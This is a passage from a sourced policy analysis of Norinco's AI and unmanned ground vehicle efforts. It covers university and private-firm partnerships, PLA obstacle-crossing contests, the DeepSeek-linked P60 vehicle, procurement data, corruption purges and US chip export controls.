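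The profiles don't give dates or tasks for these partnerships, and some of the work is probably unrelated to AI. The profile that names the Norinco group also names the Xi'an Modern Chemistry Research Institute, which works on explosives and propellants.

Norinco's China North Vehicle Research Institute also meets academics by judging a civilian robot contest. The organisers drew the expert jury from the institute, Harbin Institute of Technology, Zhejiang University and several other institutions, according to rules published in February 2018 (National Natural Science Foundation of China, *2018年世界机器人大赛─共融机器人挑战赛比赛任务说明和评分规则*, 2018). The contest was for robots that work safely alongside people and adapt to their surroundings. Its opening stage that April consisted of computer simulations, presentations of new technology and ideas from young researchers. A judge from Norinco would have seen new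 university designs early and met their designers, which is useful for finding ideas and recruits, although the rules give the contest no military purpose.

Universities can also compete with Norinco. Kania counted Beijing Institute of Technology and the private company Yunzhou Tech among the newcomers developing unmanned and autonomous weapons outside the state-owned arms groups.

### A paper on off-road driving

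A September 2025 paper listed in Beijing Institute of Technology's database shows the kind of university research that a maker of unmanned vehicles could use. The entry lists no Norinco institute, so the paper is not evidence of a Norinco partnership. Its link to the university is also uncertain, because the entry marks it as "externally published", which in such databases usually means that the researcher worked somewhere else at the time.

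In *Obstacle Recognition and Traversability Analysis of Tracked Vehicles in Off-road Environment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out to recognize unfamiliar obstacles and judge whether an unmanned tracked vehicle could get past them. Height alone is a poor guide, since tall grass and a boulder can be equally high but only the boulder will stop the vehicle. Software can tell them apart in a camera image, but it usually recognizes only the kinds of object on a fixed list, and a vehicle in open country soon encounters something that isn't on the list.

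Their method starts with open-vocabulary segmentation, in which software divides an image into regions and labels each one with a word, even if it was never specifically trained to label that kind of thing. It combines these labels with a point cloud, a large set of positions measured in three dimensions, to build a "2.5D" map. The map is an overhead grid that stores each square's height and other information, such as the type of ground.

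The software then gives the terrain a provisional grade based on its labels, so grass might count as passable and rock as doubtful. It calculates how smooth the ground is from the heights and measures features such as vertical walls. It also uses the vehicle's dimensions to predict how far the vehicle would tilt. A cost function combines all this into a single score for the risk and effort of crossing each place. The resulting map is specific to one vehicle, because a tank may be able to cross a wall that stops a small robot.

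Wang and colleagues tested the method on data from real-world experiments and compared it with similar methods. They report that it was stable and recognized obstacles comprehensively, but they give no error rates in their abstract. A vehicle would also need other software to choose a route across the map and follow it. Norinco certainly has to solve the problem of recognizing obstacles for vehicles like the VU-T2, but whether it uses this method is unknown.

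The paper appeared in *Acta Armamentarii* (兵工学报), an ordnance journal. *An overview of research on military unmanned ground vehicles*, also listed by Beijing Institute of Technology, had appeared in the same journal in 2014, four months after Norinco opened its own research centre for such vehicles. The review covered sensing, motion planning and path tracking, and described the vehicles as strategically important for unmanned ground combat. Researchers in this field have therefore written openly about its military use for more than a decade.

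### The "Crossing Obstacles" contest

The PLA Army's Equipment Department sponsored the 2016 contest, which English reports also call "Conquer Obstacle" or "Overcoming Obstacles". According to Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016*, 73 teams from 44 universities, institutes and companies entered, including teams from Norinco and Beijing Institute of Technology. The preliminary round ran from 6 to 13 September in Tahe, in the far northern province of Heilongjiang. Twenty-two teams went on to the final in Beijing, which ended on 18 October. The finalists had to carry out missions in open country, search and scout an urban battlefield, and transport loads in mountains.

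The organisers divided the vehicles into five groups. *An Autonomous Robot Contest* (2016), originally a *Popular Science* article, describes these as self-driving cars, all-terrain vehicles, small tracked robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, legged robots, and cargo vehicles. Beijing Institute of Technology entered Teli, a Toyota Land Cruiser converted to drive itself off-road. Norinco's four-legged Run 1 was one of three finalists among the legged robots, against entries from Shandong University and Beijing Jiaotong University.

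Run 1 probably came from the China North Vehicle Research Institute. The article calls it a "Da Gou" (Big Dog), the nickname of a four-legged robot that Norinco's vehicle institute had developed. According to Popular Science, Norinco had displayed that robot at an unmanned technology exhibition and intended it for infantry resupply, rescue and reconnaissance.

It is unclear whether Run 1 won its group, because Army Recognition names only two of the five winners, the PLA's Military Transportation University and Sunward, a maker of construction machinery. Those two had finalists among the self-driving cars and the cargo vehicles. The reports don't explain the scoring. If a team lost few points when a person took over the controls, a vehicle could have done well without driving itself far, so reaching the final is weak evidence of how autonomous Run 1 was.

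The contest grew quickly. In September 2018, 136 teams backed by 61 lead organisations competed at a training ground in Beijing's Changping district. *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018) gives the defence ministry's breakdown of the organisations: 26 private companies, 14 colleges, 11 research institutes and 10 state-owned enterprises. The vehicles competed in ten groups and had to perform tasks while crossing very difficult terrain. One entry ran on six triangular tracks instead of wheels. The ministry's breakdown does not name the state-owned enterprises, so it is uncertain whether Norinco entered.

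The PLA announced a fifth contest for 2023, according to CSET's study of military competitions. If the 2016 and 2018 contests were the second and third, the first probably took place in 2014 and the fourth between 2018 and 2023, but these dates are guesses based on the numbering. The 2023 contest had separate parts for a combat scenario, new concepts and algorithms. A team with good software but no vehicle could presumably enter the algorithm part, which would suit universities and small AI companies better than the earlier format did. CSET's summary does not list any entrants.

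### Scouting or buying?

The army's stated aims suggest that it used the competitions to scout for technology. According to Shephard Media's *China explores military UGV designs*, the 2016 contest was meant to explore robotic technologies that might suit the PLA. Army Recognition reported that the army afterwards spoke of bringing all sectors of society into research and matching technology more closely to its needs. The army did not promise any orders. *An Autonomous Robot Contest* compares the event with the DARPA Grand Challenges, in which the US military's research agency offered prize money to teams that built driverless cars. Those races also served to advance a technology, without any commitment to buy the winning car.

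Some other Chinese contests offer a route to sales. CSET describes a competition planned for 2025 for groups of unmanned craft working together. Its organisers promised the best equipment priority in a fast-track process. Winners of a trial of very cheap drones could enter procurement lists. CSET mentions no such reward in its short summary of the 2023 "Crossing Obstacles" contest, but the full rules may have included one.

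The vehicles' later histories also give little sign that the contests led to purchases. The army adopted the Sharp Claw I, but that vehicle is older than the 2016 contest and is not among its named finalists. Run 1 reached the final, but the four-legged robots in recent PLA drills probably come from the Mianyang institute, which was not yet part of Norinco. Sunward entered its eight-wheeled Dragon & Horse II in the 2018 contest and unveiled it at that year's Zhuhai airshow as a transport vehicle that could also carry combat modules, according to Army Recognition's *Airshow China 2018 new Dragon Horse II UGV unveiled by Sunward*. The airshow display suggests that the company was still looking for customers.

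The contests may still have affected later purchases indirectly. Officers who had watched dozens of vehicles struggle with the same slope would have had a better idea of what to require, and they could have written those requirements without naming the contest. Norinco could then have gained a clearer order from its main customer, or lost one to a competitor the army had met in Tahe or Changping.

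## How much do private AI firms contribute, and what holds Norinco back?

Private AI companies supply Norinco with software and sell the PLA many small AI products directly, but state-owned groups still earn most of the money that appears in public records. The best-documented example of their work with Norinco is the P60, an unmanned vehicle said to combine a private company's driving software with a language model from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Norinco's clearest recent difficulties have little to do with AI. It lost its chairman during an anti-corruption campaign, its arms revenue fell by almost a third in 2024, and the PLA has been pushing down the prices it pays.

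### The P60

Reuters reported in October 2025 that Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered military vehicle that February, the "Norinco P60", which could carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials had promoted it as an early example of how China was using AI to catch up with the United States. Neither Norinco nor DeepSeek answered Reuters' questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the report.

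The P60's name and driving software come from Landship, a private company in Chongqing, according to Asia Times. Self-driving specialists from Tsinghua University founded Landship in 2012 and its sister company, IDriverPlus, in 2015. Both companies use the brand name Xingji, or "star horse", and Landship calls the vehicle the Xingji P60. Norinco's trading company showed it as the CS/VP16B at the IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, from 17 to 21 February 2025. Landship announced on 27 February, after the fair, that it had put DeepSeek in the vehicle, so that claim comes from a software supplier advertising its own work.

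Landship says it combined its civilian self-driving software with DeepSeek's language models. DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download, so Landship could have installed one without DeepSeek's help, although Asia Times describes the models as "military-use". A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military, but the P60 is not evidence for or against that claim.

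It is less clear who supplied the rest. Neither Reuters nor Asia Times names the builder of the vehicle. Norinco is the most likely candidate, since it already makes all-terrain vehicles such as the Lynx family and Landship mainly sells software. The chips are also unknown. Landship wrote a white paper on military uses of DeepSeek with the Huawei unit that makes computers for self-driving vehicles, but its timetable put DeepSeek's R1 model on Huawei's system in March 2025, after the fair. The vehicle in Abu Dhabi may have carried other chips, or the model may have run on a computer elsewhere.

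Landship says the combination helps the vehicle process information and make decisions in complex, changing conditions, but this is too vague to show what the language model does. A language model is a poor choice for steering, because a moving vehicle has to react to its cameras and other sensors within a fraction of a second. It could more plausibly interpret orders. An officer might tell the vehicle to take ammunition to a platoon and stay off the main road, and the model would turn this into a destination and a list of roads to avoid. The driving software would then plan the route and steer, much as it does in a civilian vehicle. If the P60 works this way, DeepSeek does not contribute to its speed of 50 kilometres per hour.

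Landship also claims in the white paper that its technology can pick out targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. It published the paper to promote its services, and these claims are about its technology in general, not the P60. DeepSeek had released R1 only four weeks before the fair opened, so if Landship used that model, it had little time for more than a basic installation. Neither news report describes a test of the vehicle with the language model working or an order from the PLA.

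An agreement from October 2024 gives a clearer picture of how Norinco and the private developers divide the work. IDriverPlus and a Norinco factory in Harbin, Harbin No. 1 Machinery, agreed to develop unmanned all-terrain rescue vehicles together, Asia Times also reports. Unlike the reports on the P60, the agreement identifies a factory and a product. It doesn't show that the partners have built anything, and its stated purpose is rescue, though a vehicle that can reach an injured person across rough ground can also carry ammunition. Norinco, which can build vehicles that survive rough terrain, would clearly benefit from IDriverPlus's years of work on self-driving software.

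The PLA has shown some interest in this kind of product. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. That is close to what Landship advertises, but the request doesn't mention Norinco, and any supplier can install the same model.

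### What the PLA's award notices show

Procurement records give a broader view of private companies' share than a single vehicle can. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for CSET, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found these by searching procurement documents for terms such as "machine learning" and "unmanned". They then compared each result's title with a second list of terms and used an OpenAI model to assess whether the contract fitted their definition of AI-related. When the two checks disagreed, a person decided.

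Their broad definition covers hardware that might use or enable AI, such as autonomous vehicles and specialized chips, as well as data collection and labelling. The title terms included words as general as "data" and "server", so some of the contracts are probably for fairly ordinary computing.

The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues concentrated on the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and credited a subsidiary's contracts to its parent if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. This rule matters for Norinco because its institutes often work under their own names. Norinco was one of the three state-owned groups with the most contracts, alongside the electronics group CETC and the space and missile group CASC. CETC led with 90 contracts, while Norinco won at least 26.

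Of the 338 winners, 243 were nontraditional vendors, the study's term for companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned firms did, but their contracts averaged $170,048, compared with $747,340 for state-owned firms. Where the notices gave a value, state-owned firms won $242.9 million and nontraditional vendors $100.8 million, or roughly 63 and 26 percent of the total for the 338. Research institutions won the rest. They included Norinco's university partners, which sell to the PLA in their own right. Nanjing University of Science and Technology won nine contracts, and Beijing Institute of Technology was among the 15 most successful suppliers of any kind.

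The vendors' 26 percent is only a rough measure of what private companies contribute. McFaul and colleagues think many of the vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The vendors also tend to sell narrow products. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including contracts for a speech-processing and translation system and for decision-support software. Such a company competes with Norinco's software institutes but not with its tank factories.

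Sichuan Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied a complete military system. The company still had ties to the state, though. Its founder had helped design fighter aircraft at AVIC, the state aviation group, and two provincial-level governments had invested in it. McFaul and colleagues give no similar example for a land vehicle.

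Public notices don't cover the whole market. They leave out secret contracts, and the PLA has traditionally bought major weapons from a single state-owned supplier without open bidding. The contracts with a published value came to only $535.5 million over two years, and the leading state-owned firms' combined share of that was less than 2 percent of Norinco's arms revenue in 2024. Most of Norinco's military work, and perhaps most of its AI work, must therefore be missing from the data.

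Private companies' work is also partly hidden. If Norinco buys driving software from Landship and sells the finished vehicle to the PLA, the PLA's notice will name only Norinco, so the study would normally miss the kind of contribution seen in the P60. The data also has smaller gaps. About a quarter of the notices give no value, and some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing. The notices also list only the three most competitive bids. This weakens the finding that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they are known to have bid for, almost the same as the 63 percent for state-owned firms.

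McFaul and colleagues say that their findings may mean military-civil fusion is working, but they don't say that it caused this private activity. Two-thirds of the vendors were founded after 2010, and 73 of them from 2015 to 2017. Xi was promoting fusion in those years, but China's civilian technology industry was also growing very fast and would have produced many AI companies anyway. The notices show who won a contract but not why the company bid. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, subsidies and tax breaks encourage civilian companies to adapt their products for the military, but so does the prospect of better profit margins than civilian customers offer. Separating these causes would require comparable records from before the reforms, which the study doesn't have.

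The PLA's requests for proposals suggest why it turns to smaller companies. In its February 2026 study, CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suits a company adapting software it already sells better than an arms group used to long projects. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. CSET attributes the PLA's interest in commercial suppliers partly to the fact that China's arms conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization needs. However, many requests exclude companies less than three years old, which keeps out some of the newest AI developers.

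This is weaker evidence about Norinco's main business. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems, and it left most robots and autonomous vehicles for a later study. It also could not tell whether the suppliers delivered anything that worked. The requests look like many cheap experiments. If one succeeds, the PLA may still need a company like Norinco to build the result into a vehicle and manufacture it.

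### Purges and lower prices

Norinco's former chairman, Liu Shiquan, lost his seat on China's main political advisory body during Xi's anti-corruption campaign. The Wire China (2026) dates this to 2023 and adds that Norinco later replaced him as chairman. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026) dates the loss of his seat to March 2024. In the same campaign, the Party expelled Liu Weidong, a vice president of China South, in the summer of 2025. The government assigned China South's weapons business to Norinco that year. In August 2026 a court convicted a former deputy head of the agency that supervises the defence industry of bribery.

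These cases also affected Norinco's ordinary business. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which tracks the arms industry, the changes at the top of Norinco led to government reviews and delayed projects. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Norinco's arms revenue fell by 31 percent in 2024, to $14 billion, the steepest drop among the Chinese companies in SIPRI's ranking. SIPRI (2025) counts only sales of military goods and services to military customers. Arms made up 27 percent of Norinco's revenue in 2022, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China, so the group could lose a third of its arms sales and still have a large civilian income.

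SIPRI's latest figures, published on 7 December 2026, point to a partial recovery. The eight Chinese companies in its ranking together earned $98 billion from arms in 2025, 3.2 percent more than the year before, and the engine maker AECC was the only large one whose revenue fell, according to VnExpress' *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục sau chiến dịch* (2026). SIPRI's researcher Xiao Liang said most of the big groups had finished replacing their managers. Norinco's revenue presumably rose too, but it can't have returned to its old level, because it had fallen by about $6 billion in 2024 and all eight companies together gained only about $3 billion in 2025. The world's 100 largest arms companies, meanwhile, increased their revenue by 7.7 percent, according to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026).

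Norinco's defence revenue fell by 10 percent from 2021 to 2025 after inflation, while China's defence spending grew, according to an analysis by Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, summarized in Rzeczpospolita. They blame the purges and a 2019 pricing reform. Before the reform, a supplier of major weapons usually received its costs plus 5 percent, so a more expensive weapon brought a bigger profit. The PLA now negotiates harder and uses competitive bidding more. One Norinco subsidiary, China North Communications Technology, explicitly linked its fall in revenue to the new pricing. This part of the decline is a success for the PLA, which gets the same equipment for less, but it leaves Norinco less profit to spend on research.

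The purges are therefore a better explanation for late projects than for any weakness in AI. None of these accounts identifies an unmanned vehicle or AI system that Norinco delayed or cancelled. Béraud-Sudreau and Nouwens expect the revenue of China's arms groups to grow again as the purges fade and the new Five-Year Plan takes effect.

### Chips and American restrictions

Norinco may also depend on foreign chips, though more for developing AI than for running it in a vehicle. Training a large model takes very powerful chips, but a smaller model can often run on much weaker ones. Landship's white paper described a plan to run DeepSeek's language software on two Chinese chips, Huawei's 310P and Rockchip's RK3588. DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on about 2,000 American Nvidia H800 chips, according to Asia Times. A vehicle with Chinese chips can therefore rely on a model trained on American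 ones. New export controls would not disable that model, though they could slow the development of its successors.

Universities and laboratories linked to the PLA still use American chips. Reuters found that over two years, academics at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons, the group that includes Norinco's two main university partners, filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips. The same institutions filed 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not determine whether the institutions had bought the Nvidia chips before the United States banned their export to China in September 2022. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory was still seeking 16 Nvidia H100 chips in May 2025, but also that many PLA requests required Chinese technology.

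Opinions differ on how much the controls hurt. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters that they had affected its AI research "to some degree". A spokesman for Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in looser controls, said that China had more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. None of this evidence concerns Norinco directly. A chip shortage could plausibly limit the research Norinco draws on, but it has not been proven to hold back the company's vehicles.

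The September 2022 ban applies to all of China, so it covers Norinco without naming it. Other American measures apply to named organisations. In June 2021, Executive Order 14032 listed the Norinco group, China South and the tank maker Inner Mongolia First Machinery among companies whose publicly traded securities Americans may not buy or sell. The order does not stop anyone from selling goods to these companies. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exporters may not send controlled goods without a licence. The European Union has no comparable sanctions on China's arms industry, according to MERICS, though it has had an arms embargo on China since 1989.

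Restrictions on named companies work best against large, well-known ones. McFaul and colleagues found that the vast majority of nontraditional vendors were under no US sanctions. Most are young and small, and many sell the same product to civilian and military customers, so officials may not notice their PLA contracts or may hesitate to cut off legitimate trade. Ownership can also change. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, on the Entity List since 2019, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives. Over the next few years, iFlytek Digital won more of the PLA's published AI contracts than any other nontraditional vendor.
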